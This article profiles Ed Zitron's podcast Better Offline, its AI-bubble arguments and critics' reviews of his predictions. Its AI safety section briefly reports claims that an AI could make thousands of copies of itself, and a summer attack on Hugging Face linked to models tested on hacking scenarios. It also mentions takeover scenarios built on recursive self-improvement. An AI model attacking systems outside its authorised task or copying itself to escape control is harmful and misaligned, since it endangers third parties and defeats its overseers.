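# Better Offline, Ed Zitron's podcast on the tech industry and the AI bubble

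## The host, the network and how the show is made

*Better Offline* is a podcast about the technology industry. Ed Zitron, a British writer and publicist who lives in the United States, has hosted it since early 2024 for Cool Zone Media, a podcast network, and iHeartMedia, an American radio company. In its first weeks the show covered headsets, cryptocurrency and Elon Musk's charity. Its main subject has since become the claim that generative AI is a financial bubble.

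Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video or code in response to a request. Most of Zitron's argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems trained on large amounts of text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who call AI a "bubble" claim that investment in it far exceeds what the business can earn back, so prices and spending must collapse.

### A publicist who attacks the industry

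Zitron began as a games journalist. The biography on his website, *About Where's Your Ed At*, lists the magazines PC Zone and CVG and the site Eurogamer among his early employers. By about 2008 he was moving into public relations, and in 2013 he founded his own agency, EZPR. He has written two books on public relations, including *Fire Your Publicist*. In 2020 he started Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter about the tech industry. It had 300 readers at first, according to Parker Molloy's *The Man Calling Bullshit on the AI Boom* (2025).

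Zitron had made podcasts before *Better Offline*. Between 2016 and 2018, he and the writer Felix Biederman made two seasons of *The Scumbag*, a satirical show about the darker corners of the internet. A contributor's note at Scientific American credits him with another podcast, *15 Minutes in Hell*.

Zitron still runs EZPR, a public relations firm that the Daily Dot's *Ed Zitron* page describes as serving consumer-tech startups. Longreads (2025), in its recommendation of a Wired profile of Zitron, says that most of his clients are tech companies and that some work in AI. He therefore helps AI companies get press coverage while calling the AI industry a fraud on his podcast.

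Over lunch in Manhattan, Tommy Craggs asked Zitron whether the ranting had lost EZPR any business (*The Many Sides of Ed Zitron*, 2026). Zitron said no, though one client had felt he was being a little mean to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, given how hard it is to found a company. Zitron told the client that "this isn't about you" and went on to call Altman a terrible businessman whose company was burning billions of dollars. He sees his day job as a reason for his anger, because he runs a small firm that fails if it loses more than it makes, and he finds it offensive that people celebrate founders who lose five or ten billion dollars in a year.

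After interviewing Zitron on his own podcast, the marketing author Guy Kawasaki gave a favorable account, saying that Zitron keeps his personal writing separate from client work and takes on only clients he respects. Craggs was less satisfied. He asked, "Can a flack be a prophet on the side?" and called the arrangement an "obvious contradiction" that Zitron does not hide but rarely discusses.

The conflict of interest is unusual, because a publicist with AI companies as clients would ordinarily gain by talking AI up. Craggs's profile does cast doubt on Zitron's sincerity. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu discusses a long comment in which Zitron described himself as emotionally honest and thorough. Luu thought that the profile, if accurate, was a reason to lean towards disbelief. A listener might have a more practical worry about episodes that touch a client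 or a client's rival. The safeguard in those cases is the separation Kawasaki describes, which rests on Zitron's word.

### Cool Zone Media, the rot economy and the launch

Cool Zone Media is the network behind *Behind the Bastards*, journalist Robert Evans's show about the worst people in history. It makes its programs with iHeartPodcasts, the podcast arm of iHeartMedia, a large media corporation whose consumer brand is iHeartRadio. Podnews' *Better Offline* page, which draws on the show's public feed, lists Cool Zone Media and iHeartPodcasts as producers and iHeartMedia as the copyright holder. Zitron's attacks on corporate greed therefore reach listeners through a large corporation. The show carries advertising, but Cool Zone sells a subscription that removes the ads from all its shows.

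The network invited Zitron to make a podcast in 2023, the year one of his newsletters, "The Rot Economy", went viral. The idea in it underlies nearly everything on the show. The rot economy is his name for an economy in which tech firms pursue growth at the expense of their products and users. He argues, roughly, that investors reward growth more than a good, steady business, so a company that already has most of the customers it will ever get must find growth elsewhere. It can squeeze more money out of those customers or sell them something new whether or not they want it. Either way, the product gets worse while the company looks healthier.

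Other writers have likened this idea to "enshittification", Cory Doctorow's word for the decay of online platforms as their owners take more and more of the value for themselves. Zitron emphasizes the role of investors more. He also uses the idea to explain the AI boom. In a November 2024 talk that Luu quotes, he said that none of the big companies "really know how to grow" any longer, so they will push AI into everything.

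Zitron announced the podcast in a short newsletter, *Introducing: Better Offline*, when two episodes were already out. The announcement is undated, but the launch falls within a period of about six weeks in early 2024. The second episode is about Zitron's time with Apple's Vision Pro, a headset released on February 2, 2024. On March 14, Paris Marx (2024), who hosts *Tech Won't Save Us*, another podcast critical of the industry, welcomed Zitron back as the host of a new show started "just recently".

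In the first episode, Evans joined Zitron to discuss the rot economy. In the second, "An Autopsy of Apple's Vision Pro", Zitron reviewed the $3,500 device and interviewed Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal. He asked her what Apple was thinking in selling such an unfinished product.

Zitron described the next four episodes in *One Month of Better Offline*. One covered how Gemini, the Winklevoss twins' cryptocurrency exchange, lost a billion dollars of its customers' money. Another covered the accusation that Mark Zuckerberg lied about the metaverse, the virtual world he renamed Facebook's parent company after. In the fifth, David Fahrenthold of the New York Times explained how little Musk's foundation gives away, and in the sixth, Evans returned to discuss how venture capital had ruined the industry's ability to invent things. None of the six is mainly about generative AI. The show's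 official description, which has hardly changed since the launch, mentions "cryptocurrency scumbags" and greedy venture capitalists but not AI. The bubble argument grew out of a complaint about growth that Zitron had already made about other products.

### What goes out in the feed

The show's description lists storytelling, interviews and panels, and the first month included the first two. The metaverse episode is the clearest early example of a scripted episode, in which Zitron tells a story alone and argues a case as he goes. When a case is too long for one episode, he spreads it over several parts. The Fahrenthold episode is a conventional interview, in which Zitron asks a reporter about his findings. The Vision Pro episode mixes the two formats.

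Zitron records panel episodes, called "Radio Better Offline", at iHeartRadio's studio in New York. His guests on the panel dated April 9, 2025, on Audible's *Better Offline* page were Allison Morrow of CNN, Paris Martineau of The Information and Ed Ongweso Jr., who writes the Tech Bubble newsletter. They discussed the collapse of the AI bubble, which the episode notes treat as settled, and the reckoning that the tech press would face afterwards. They also discussed "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, which the notes dismiss as "fan fiction".

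The monologue, the show's shortest format, is a weekly episode in which Zitron speaks alone about the news. *Monologue: The Future Is Ours*, from November 2026, lasts ten minutes and 25 seconds. Zitron made it after the US midterm elections and argued that the Democrats' gains were a bad sign for investment in AI. In the episode notes, he linked to a Bloomberg article on how the result would affect data-center construction and a Stateline report that voters across the country had rejected data centers. He also uses the podcast to sell his premium newsletter, and the notes offer ten dollars off a year's subscription, along with links to a merchandise shop, a Reddit forum and a Discord server.

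*Better Offline* releases episodes more often than the "weekly show" in its description suggests. Podstatus' *Better Offline* page (2026) listed 223 episodes when the latest was dated March 20, 2026, or about two a week since the launch. Pod Engine's *Better Offline* page lists 290, without a clear date for the count. At the same pace, the show would have reached roughly that number late in 2026. Both figures include monologues as well as full-length programs, and the feed has also carried promotional items, such as the introduction to another show, *Sixteenth Minute (of Fame)*, which appears on Cool Zone Media's *Better Offline* page at Apple.

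### The Google Search episode

Zitron turns his newsletter writing into scripts for the show. For example, the April 25, 2024 episode, "The Man That Destroyed Google Search", adapts an investigation he had published in his newsletter two days earlier as "The Man Who Killed Google Search".

His evidence was internal Google emails from early 2019, made public through the US government's antitrust case against the company. Advertising executives had raised an alarm because search was bringing in less money than planned. Ben Gomes, who then ran search, worried in the emails that his team was getting too close to the money. In 2020 Prabhakar Raghavan, previously the head of advertising, took over search. Zitron accuses Raghavan of killing the product by putting advertising profit ahead of relevant results.

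The story makes very good radio because it gives the rot economy, an abstract idea about incentives, a date, a paper trail and a culprit. The emails are real evidence of a fight inside Google between people who wanted better results and people who wanted more revenue, but much weaker evidence that search got worse because the revenue side's man won.

Luu makes this objection at length, though in response to the November 2024 talk rather than the episode itself. In that talk, Zitron repeated the charge and called Raghavan a "class traitor" to computer scientists. Luu thinks Zitron never credibly shows that Raghavan did severe harm. Luu also reports that the Google search engineers who have commented on the story do not seem to think Raghavan was the only cause of search's troubles, or even a major one.

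Luu worked at Google in 2013, when the company was changing the background color of its ads to make them look more like search results. An earlier study had found that the closer the resemblance, the more often users mistook one for the other. When Luu asked about the change, a search engineer explained that nobody could make ads nearly identical to results in a single step, because colleagues who cared about users would object. But each small test that moved the ads a little closer made a lot more money, so the change would come over years, in steps too small to fight over. Luu says this is what happened, and that it would have happened whoever was in charge.

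This is one remembered conversation with an unnamed engineer, and Luu reports the other engineers' views second-hand. Still, it dates the pressure on search to seven years before Raghavan took the job, which is hard to reconcile with a story that blames him for the decline. It does fit Zitron's theory of the rot economy, and a product that gets slightly worse with every profitable test, while the people who object never quite have a case, illustrates that theory better than the story he broadcast. Luu accepts much of the theory's factual basis, agreeing that Google search has serious problems and that the company has increasingly put revenue ahead of its users.

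Luu objects to Zitron's portrayal of Gomes as the hero and Raghavan as the villain, and regards this as a habit of Zitron's, as if his picture of how companies work came from films about them. Luu also points out that the charge against Raghavan conflicts with the rest of the talk. If Raghavan traded quality for revenue, then Google was making more money from search, which is inconsistent with Google being so short of growth that it had to grab at AI.

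### Awards

The Google story probably won the show its main prize, a 2025 Webby Award. The Webbys are annual prizes for work on the internet. In each category, the International Academy of Digital Arts and Sciences chooses the Webby winner, and the public votes for the People's Voice winner. In the notes to the April 2025 panel, Zitron asked listeners to vote for the Google Search episode as best business podcast episode. iHeartMedia (2025) lists *Better Offline* as the winner of the Webby for Best Business Individual Episode, not the People's Voice award, but does not give the episode's title.

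The organizers' announcement, *29th Annual Webby Awards Announce 2025 Winners* (2025), lists only some of the winners and omits *Better Offline*. But it credits iHeartMedia's podcasts with six Webbys and eight People's Voice awards, and iHeartMedia's list adds up to six Webbys only if *Better Offline* is counted.

In the same year, iHeart (2025) nominated the show for Best Technology at its own podcast awards, but the prize went to *Hard Fork*, the New York Times's technology podcast. According to Zitron's biography, Esquire, Vulture and The Information listed *Better Offline* among the best podcasts of 2024.

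## What the show says about AI: money, usefulness and risk

### Predictions from April 2024 to November 2026

Zitron first devoted a pair of episodes to generative AI when *Better Offline* was seven weeks old. In "Are We At Peak AI?", released on April 10, 2024, he asked whether the technology was already about as good as it would get, and discussed four problems with LLMs that he thought were nearly impossible to overcome. Two days later, in "The AI Bubble Is Bursting", he discussed the billions that every major tech firm was betting on generative AI. He saw many signs that the bubble was about to pop, though the episode description gives no date.

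In May he made a narrower prediction about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in an episode titled "OpenAI's Video Generating AI Is Dead On Arrival". He called generating video with AI nearly impossible and talked to Walter Woodman of Shy Kids, who had made the film *Air Head* with Sora.

In June's "The Rot-Com Bubble", Zitron used growth figures to support his argument about the rot economy. Only 100 million people had come online between 2022 and 2023, and growth had slowed at almost every major web platform since 2021. He counted generative AI, along with the metaverse and cryptocurrency, among the useless products the industry was pushing in response.

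In July, Zitron found support from a less likely source, a Goldman Sachs report in which several economists doubted that AI would repay the spending on it. He went through the report in the episode *Pop Culture*, whose description read, "When the money gets nervous, so should you." That is a fair point, since an investment bank has more to gain from a boom than a podcaster does. But the report also included much more hopeful forecasts from Goldman's own analysts, so opinion within the bank was divided. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and one of the doubters in the report, came on the show a week after the episode.

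On August 14, in "How The AI Bubble Bursts", Zitron said the markets had begun to lose confidence in a $200 billion bet. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, had also delayed its new Blackwell line. The description of an episode two days later begins "As the AI bubble collapses". In September, Nvidia's shares lost a record $279 billion of value in a day, and Zitron responded with an episode about its chief executive's clothes, with the menswear writer Derek Guy.

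Better Offline's notes to the April 2025 panel described the bubble as still collapsing and discussed what would follow "once the bubble truly bursts".

In a January 2026 monologue called "The Year Ahead", Zitron predicted that 2026 would be the bubble's year of reckoning, because generative AI was getting neither cheaper nor more effective while the money kept coming. One of his examples was Thinking Machines, a startup that had raised billions without, he said, a clear product or business plan. If OpenAI failed, he expected it to bring the rest down brutally. He also compared more than $178.5 billion of data-center deals with less than $1 billion of revenue from AI computing outside the giant cloud companies. Some of that gap comes from timing, since a data center takes years to build and earns nothing until it opens.

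Two weeks later he finished a four-part series with the most specific forecast of all. In *AI Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble*, Zitron (2026) said that Nvidia's revenue would inevitably fall by 40 to 90 percent, and that the damage would spread to Oracle, the major tech companies and venture capital. That range is very wide, running from a terrible slump for Nvidia to nearly the end of its present business.

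By April the show's predictions had again become less specific about timing. In Better Offline's *More, Everything, Forever With Adam Becker* (2026), Zitron and his guest, a science writer, warned that the bubble would pop "eventually" and perhaps set off a backlash against the industry. The November monologue on the US midterms added that the boom faced a political threat, but Zitron's episode notes give no date for a collapse. In another monologue from around that time, he accused Amazon of warehousing billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

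The forecast for 2026 has the clearest deadline of these forecasts. Words like "bursting" and "collapsing" describe something already under way, so a listener in August 2024 or April 2025 could check little except whether prices had fallen yet. Zitron's reasons for expecting a collapse are much more precise than his dates.

### What the revenue figures mean

Zitron set out most of those reasons in September 2025, in a three-part guide to arguing with "AI boosters", the show's dismissive term for people who promote AI or defend its prospects. In it, he answers the claims that boosters make most often.

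Zitron criticizes the annualized revenue figures that AI companies like to announce. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A startup that reports $200 million of it has taken in about $16.7 million in a single month, and may never have earned $200 million in any year. If its monthly sales had climbed in equal steps from nothing to that level over twelve months, it would have earned about $108 million that year, a little over half the headline number. The company also chooses which month to multiply. If customers try the product and leave, the company won't earn the rest of the $200 million.

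None of this makes the annualized figure false, and if a company's sales keep growing, it will underestimate sales over the next twelve months. Zitron objects that reporters and investors repeat the figure as if the company had already received the money, and seldom mention the costs alongside it.

He treats ChatGPT's audience the same way. At the time, OpenAI had more than 700 million weekly users, which boosters cited as proof of success. Zitron asked how many of them paid. OpenAI had about 20 million subscribers and 5 million business customers, together roughly 3.6 percent of its weekly users. Paying customers would be a smaller share of monthly users, because more people use a service in a month than in a week.

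The low share matters because of inference cost, which is what a company pays to run a model for users after training it. With most software, an extra free user costs almost nothing, but each question to a chatbot uses computing power on expensive chips. On this view, most of ChatGPT's audience is an expense that grows with the service's popularity. Boosters reply that the price of running a model keeps falling. Zitron answers that newer models do far more computing for each response, so a lower price per unit need not mean a lower bill.

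Even the paying customers may not pay much. California State University agreed to pay $15 million a year to give ChatGPT to about 500,000 students and staff. That is $30 a person, or $2.50 a month, when an ordinary subscriber paid $20 a month. If all 5 million of OpenAI's business customers had paid the university's rate, they would have brought in $150 million a year, a trivial sum for a company losing billions. Most of them surely paid more, but the deal shows how little revenue a "business customer" can bring in, which is why Zitron distrusts customer counts that come without prices.

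The arithmetic here is sound, but it depends on subscriptions being the main business, which may not be true of a service with hundreds of millions of users.

### Amazon, Uber and fiber-optic cable

A company can lose money for years and still succeed. Boosters have three favorite precedents for this, and Zitron explains in part of the guide why he thinks each one fails.

Zitron argues that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's business of renting out computing power, met an existing need, while the AI industry has spent the money first and is still looking for one. Amazon was already running large computer systems for its own shop, and the companies that rented from it already needed servers and knew what they would do with them. The business cost a great deal before it made a profit, but it cost far less than the AI build-out and took many more years.

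Uber lost billions before it made money. Zitron points out that it sold rides, which anyone could understand, and that its drivers brought their own cars. Uber spent much of what it lost on discounts and expansion, which it could cut back once it had the customers. An AI company can't cut its spending as easily, because the computing it pays for is the product.

Zitron rejects the third comparison, which is between AI data centers and the fiber-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s. They laid far more than anyone needed and many went bankrupt, but the cable went on to carry the modern internet. The argument is that AI spending will also leave something valuable behind, even if there is a crash and investors lose everything. Zitron replies that the hardware is too different. He says cable lasts for decades, costs little to maintain and will carry any kind of data, while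 the graphics processing units (GPUs) that fill an AI data center become obsolete within years, use huge amounts of electricity and suit a much narrower range of work.

By January 2026 this had become one of his main arguments that AI is worse than the dot-com bubble. Zitron said that the waste of capital was just as bad, that the products were unreliable, and that this time the infrastructure would have no other use when the bubble burst. He also expected more harm to society, because the industry had deceived so many people about what its products could do.

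Zitron's argument about fiber is the strongest of the three. GPUs do age faster than cable, though the buildings and power connections would outlast the GPUs. His Uber argument is weaker, since an AI company can raise prices or limit free use, much as Uber cut its discounts. The main disagreement is over whether customers would stay, which depends on how useful the product is.

### Popular without being useful

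Zitron accepts that people use ChatGPT but does not think its popularity proves much. The press has written about it constantly since 2022, executives have told everyone that it will change their working lives, and it is free to try. Under those conditions, he argues, almost any free website would draw hundreds of millions of visitors. He sees no plain account of what the product is for. In his telling, the companies sell a vague promise about what AI will do later, and users and reporters fill in the details themselves.

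Some AI reaches people who never asked for it. When Google began placing AI-written answers in its search results in May 2024, Better Offline ran the episode "AI Is Breaking Google", with Lily Ray, a specialist in search rankings. Zitron accused Google of showing users error-prone answers so that Wall Street would think the company innovative.

He took his account of the errors partly from philosophy. In July 2024 he interviewed Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow, who had published a paper classifying ChatGPT's output as "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who tries to hide the truth, Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care what is true. The three argued that the term fits ChatGPT because its makers built it to produce likely text, some of which is true, and not to represent the world. If they are right, false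 answers follow from the design, and more training may make them rarer without removing the cause.

That would explain why a chatbot can impress people and still disappoint them at work. The April 2026 episode with Becker included the claim that AI often makes more work for journalists and other writers who rely on it than their old methods did, while giving them a false sense of having got something done. If so, users' satisfaction is weak evidence that AI helps them, because they would report a gain whether or not there was one.

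The show's best guest on whether AI is useful is Nik Suresh, an Australian tech worker. He first appeared in July 2024, after writing a blog post in whose title he threatened to piledrive anyone who mentions AI again. When he returned in July 2026, the claim about usefulness was easier to test: companies' AI projects fail more often than their ordinary IT projects. Suresh mostly blamed managers. He said some executives will fire an employee who doubts that AI is the future, and that he had never seen anything like it. Executives like that will start projects their employees don't believe in, and will hear very little about how those projects are going.

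Suresh also joked that he was the only person in Melbourne not doing AI projects around the clock, and that sensible clients had never been easier to find. If his skepticism attracts clients, he probably meets a disproportionate number of companies that regret an AI project, though that doesn't make him wrong. His account is also better evidence of bad management than of a bad product, because executives who punish doubt could waste money even on software that works.

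### Human-level AI as "fan fiction"

If LLMs are this limited, forecasts of machines that match or surpass people must be fantasy, and the show treats them that way. For example, it described "AI 2027" as "fan fiction". In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research, improve themselves faster and faster, and far surpass human abilities within a few years.

Zitron gives an argument for the insult. Every step of such a scenario depends on AI that can build better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Zitron thinks nobody has put this idea into practice, and he sees no route to it from LLMs, which make things up and, by his account, had stopped getting much better. He therefore considers any scenario that starts by assuming it to be fiction, however detailed. This objection depends on his view of LLMs, so anyone who thinks the models are still improving quickly has no reason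 to accept it.

Zitron also denies that the AI labs are keeping much stronger models to themselves. That claim is a common and convenient reply to people who find the public chatbots unimpressive, since outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model. His denial fits his view of the industry's finances, in which a company that loses billions and must keep raising money has a strong reason to sell its best product. But a lab might hold a model back for a while because it is still testing it, or because the model costs too much to run for the public.

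Better Offline attributes rich and well-informed people's belief in such futures to their circumstances. In the April 2026 episode, it argued that tech billionaires are insulated from the consequences of being wrong, which allows them to make ever more detached claims.

### AI safety as a "cult"

Zitron is also hostile to people who fear advanced AI. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, and issued a public warning. *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (Merchant, 2026) recounts Coxon's claim that almost everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI believes there is a decent chance that their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Coxon added that the companies were not acting responsibly.

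That month Zitron made an episode on the AI safety movement, the researchers and campaigners who work to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. His guests were Becker and Cal Newport, a computer scientist who appears often on the show, and they called the movement a cult. Zitron (2026) gives the reasons most clearly in the accompanying newsletter, *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*. He first complains that Coxon's warning has almost no substance. He quotes Emily Forlini of Fortune, who noted that Coxon named no project to shut down, produced no emails or screenshots, and proposed no law. Zitron mockingly paraphrases the warning as Coxon having heard a lot of his colleagues say such things.

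This comes closest to justifying the word "cult". Coxon's evidence, as Zitron presents it, is that the insiders believe, and a belief deserves suspicion when people hold it because everyone around them does. But these insiders see new models before anyone else does, so their agreement may be some evidence that they are right, even when they explain it badly.

Zitron also objects to Coxon's description of AI as something that nobody can control. He sees it as "poorly-programmed cloud software" running on the computers of the world's largest companies. He thinks the difference matters because a company is to blame if it sells a faulty product, whereas no one in particular is at fault if the danger is an unstoppable being. He also finds it absurd to imagine an AI making ten thousand copies of itself, as Coxon claimed it could, because an LLM takes up terabytes of memory.

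His main example is an attack that summer on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for testing them. Some accounts described the AI as having "plans" of its own. Zitron cited Newport's explanation that OpenAI was testing new models on ExploitGym, a set of 869 cybersecurity scenarios. Most pair a particular system with a hacking challenge, such as breaking in to reach a protected file, and usually suggest a weakness to exploit. The models were trying to break into things because OpenAI had told them to. This is a useful correction to the idea that the AI had a will of its own, but it does less to explain how an outside company came to be attacked. When Wired pressed Coxon about the incident, which Zitron considers the only tangible thing in the warning, Coxon did not want to dwell on it.

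Zitron is angriest about what Coxon left out. He lists a lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role as a "suicide coach", a murder-suicide, mass shootings in Florida and Canada in which he says the chatbot played a part, and the gas turbines that power an xAI data center and, he says, poison Black communities nearby. In his view, these are the dangers of AI, they have already happened, and people who talk about extinction draw attention away from them. Zitron, who has worked in public relations himself, even suspects that a nonprofit or a PR firm arranged Coxon's television interview. But Coxon's silence about present harms is evidence about Coxon's priorities, not about whether the larger warning is true.

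Merchant, who was a guest on the show in 2024, agrees with Zitron that AI will not wipe out humanity and that what the big tech companies are already doing is bad enough. Zitron thinks the public is afraid of things AI cannot do, but Merchant thinks this fear may help the movement against the companies.

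## Where critics disagree, and what the evidence shows

In 2026, the writer Kelsey Piper compared Zitron's articles from 2024 with those from 2026, and another writer, Dan Luu, scored his predictions. Both judged mainly articles and talks, but Zitron makes the same claims on *Better Offline*, so much of their criticism also applies to particular episodes.

### From "nobody uses it" to fraud

Piper wrote *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* for The Argument in April, after reading several hundred thousand words of Zitron's recent coverage. She compared his March 2024 article "Have we reached Peak AI?" with one from April 2026, and much preferred the older one. In it, Zitron quoted companies admitting on earnings calls that AI had made no difference to their business. He argued that AI would have to get a lot better before it could make a profit, and doubted that it would. About three weeks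 later, he asked the same question on the show, in "Are We At Peak AI?" Piper says the bubble theory seemed plausible to her too at the time.

By 2026 the argument no longer included those companies. Zitron wrote that he had looked for real examples of businesses using Claude and found little beyond announcements of vague partnerships. Piper replied that Amazon's customer service bot and thousands of others run on Claude.

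In place of the old evidence, she finds more and more accusations of fraud. When OpenAI announced that it was taking in $2 billion a month, Zitron compared it to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. He said he had no proof, but would bet that OpenAI was counting the value of free usage as revenue, which Piper points out would be a straightforward crime. He also found it hard to believe that Anthropic's monthly revenue had gone from $700 million in December 2025 to more than $2.3 billion in April. The only other explanation he offered was an "industry-wide token-burning psychosis". (Tokens are the small chunks of text by which AI companies measure and price usage.)

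Zitron was entitled to change his argument, since the companies had also changed. But accusing a company of fraud requires better evidence than doubting demand, and a suspiciously fast growth rate is weak evidence. Piper also thinks the accusations reinforce each other. If the revenue is fake, so is any investment plan that relies on it, and anyone who takes the plan seriously looks complicit. It is hard to see what a company could publish that would count as evidence against the accusations.

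Piper's best objection may be in a footnote. Zitron says that the industry is building far more data centers than it can ever fill, and also that many of them are late or canceled. Piper complains that he counts each as a separate point against AI without asking how they interact. Both may be true, but the second should make the first less of a problem. The show has the same tension. In January 2026 Zitron called the build-out a huge waste of capital, and in November he treated voters' rejection of data centers as more bad news for the boom. He could reconcile the two by showing that the companies have already borrowed the money, because a half-built data center earns nothing while the interest falls due.

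### Luu's review of the predictions

Luu concludes in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Zitron has generally been wrong about both the technology and the money. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying good or bad ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped untestable predictions and scored only those whose outcome was known.

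Some of Zitron's predictions were badly wrong. He called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and said it should have been the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Gemini ended the year with 750 million users. Pichai had already reported more than 650 million monthly users in a statement that the programmer Willison quotes. Zitron also said that Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion.

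Luu cares more about how sure Zitron sounded than about how many times he was wrong. Someone who calls a forecast so absurd that people should lose their jobs over it should almost never be wrong, and Zitron often is. His confidence doesn't seem to depend on the evidence. When the radio program *On the Media* asked how he could be so certain of a collapse, he said "I feel it in my soul", according to the Wired profile quoted by Longreads.

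The example Luu works through in most detail is the November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. He had made a similar case on the show that June, in "The Rot-Com Bubble". Luu sets the claim against the companies' revenue by calendar year, with growth over the year before:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
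|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135bn (+16%) | $165bn (+22%) | $201bn (+22%) | $117bn (+30%) |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307bn (+9%) | $350bn (+14%) | $403bn (+15%) | $230bn (+23%) |
| Microsoft | $228bn (+12%) | $262bn (+15%) | $305bn (+17%) | $173bn (+18%) |

Operating profit also rose between 2023 and 2025, from $47 billion to $83 billion at Meta, from $84 billion to $129 billion at Alphabet and from $101 billion to $143 billion at Microsoft. Zitron based his claim that Meta was declining on a fall in Facebook's monthly users, apparently taken from Similarweb, an outside firm that estimates web traffic. Meta's own figures show no sustained fall.

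One partial defense of Zitron is that Microsoft and Alphabet rent computing power to AI companies, so some of their recent growth could disappear if those companies failed. He complains that the big cloud firms credit AI for their growth without saying how much money it makes. But this defense doesn't apply to Meta, the company he said was dying, because its revenue comes mainly from advertising.

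Luu tries to be fair about what counts as a miss. A Reddit user had mocked Zitron for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money. Luu left this prediction out because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options. He also expects his own review to contain errors, and ChatGPT chose the predictions, so they aren't a random sample. Those are reasons to be careful with any overall score, but the forecasts about Gemini and Meta were still wrong.

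Zitron's predictions became harder to score over time. He wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and after November 2025 most of the predictions Luu saw were untestable or not yet due. The January 2026 monologue is an exception, because in it he named 2026 as the year of reckoning. On November 20, six weeks before the year ended, Zitron (2026) wrote in *Bursting Bubbles* that the bubble "is yet to burst" but was "very much on the way to doing so".

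The blogger Nick Heer thinks even Piper is too generous to Zitron. Heer defines a skeptic as someone who asks questions in good faith and builds a view from the answers. In *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, Heer (2026) places Zitron "much closer to conspiracy thinking", which starts from real facts and bends them to fit a story. That seems right about the fraud theory, but it is unfair as a description of the arithmetic on annualized revenue, which anyone can check.

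Zitron has mostly answered such criticism in general terms. Vanity Fair asked him one question about his wrong predictions, and Heer complains in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* that he brushed it off by saying he had learned a lot in two years. In *Bursting Bubbles*, Zitron says that anyone who calls a bubble early is told that being early is the same as being wrong, while boosters never have to explain who will win, how, or when. That is a fair criticism of some boosters, but an awkward one for Zitron to make because he has stopped predicting dates himself.

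### Have the models stopped improving?

In the summer of 2024, Zitron wrote that generative AI was peaking, "if it hasn't already peaked", and could do little more than it was already doing. The early bubble episodes were based on this premise, which has turned out to be wrong.

The Remote Labor Index is a useful test because it measures finished work. It gives AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) freelance projects that clients paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

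In an undated interview, IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, Zitron called benchmarks rigged because companies train their models to do well on them. He said the models' actual abilities were "basically the same" as a year earlier, except perhaps in coding. Training for the test is a real problem with quizzes, but it is a much less convincing explanation for a sixteenfold rise in scores on varied projects judged against a professional's work. The best model still falls short on most of those projects, which supports Zitron's advice not to leave AI to work unsupervised.

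Luu explains one reason Zitron's 2024 argument failed. Zitron thought the models already made things up about as rarely as they ever would, so their performance could not improve much. Luu noted that same year that a programmer could run a model in a loop until its code ran and passed its tests. The model still makes mistakes, but the loop catches many of them. The Glasgow philosophers who came on the show may therefore be right that false answers follow from the design, but this need not limit what the systems can do.

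Zitron's record on video is more mixed. He did badly on the technology, which is far better than in May 2024, when he called generating video with AI nearly impossible. Luu says people now make quite a lot of footage with AI and that this is upending cheaper video work. But Sora, which Zitron called dead on arrival, is gone. One of his defenders, in a Hacker News thread begun by simianwords, took this as a sign that he was right, because by "fixed" Zitron means a business that justifies the spending.

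He was also wrong to deny that the labs have stronger models than they sell. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. OpenAI used an experimental model that it did not plan to release for months. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The main result comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

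In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) now concedes that LLMs can do "more" than they used to, though he puts the word in quotation marks. Asked to imagine what they might do in another year, he answers, "the same thing, I guess?"

### Are people getting anything for their money?

Critics have long charged that Zitron never uses the products. In *Anti-AI hyperbole*, Belshaw, who was using GPT-4 every day, had some sympathy for one of Zitron's early essays but did not believe Zitron's remark that he knew nobody who used ChatGPT.

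The *Manifesto* answers that Zitron does experiment with LLMs. He used one to fix his son's Minecraft add-on, which took half an hour of trial and error. Another installed a Pokémon mod, then broke several things when he asked it to check the controller. He admits that having the mod installed was useful, and that LLMs can speed up small units of work that a person can keep track of. He wouldn't trust them with anything important, and thinks this is a pitiful return on more than a trillion dollars.

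Piper, by contrast, pays $100 a month for Claude and says it is worth comfortably more than that to her. She uses it to reproduce academic papers, put coding projects online and find out which books are missing from a school library. Her examples are no more representative than his. The adoption figures are better evidence. About 30 percent of Fortune 500 companies have an enterprise deal with a leading AI startup, and more than half of Americans use a chatbot every week.

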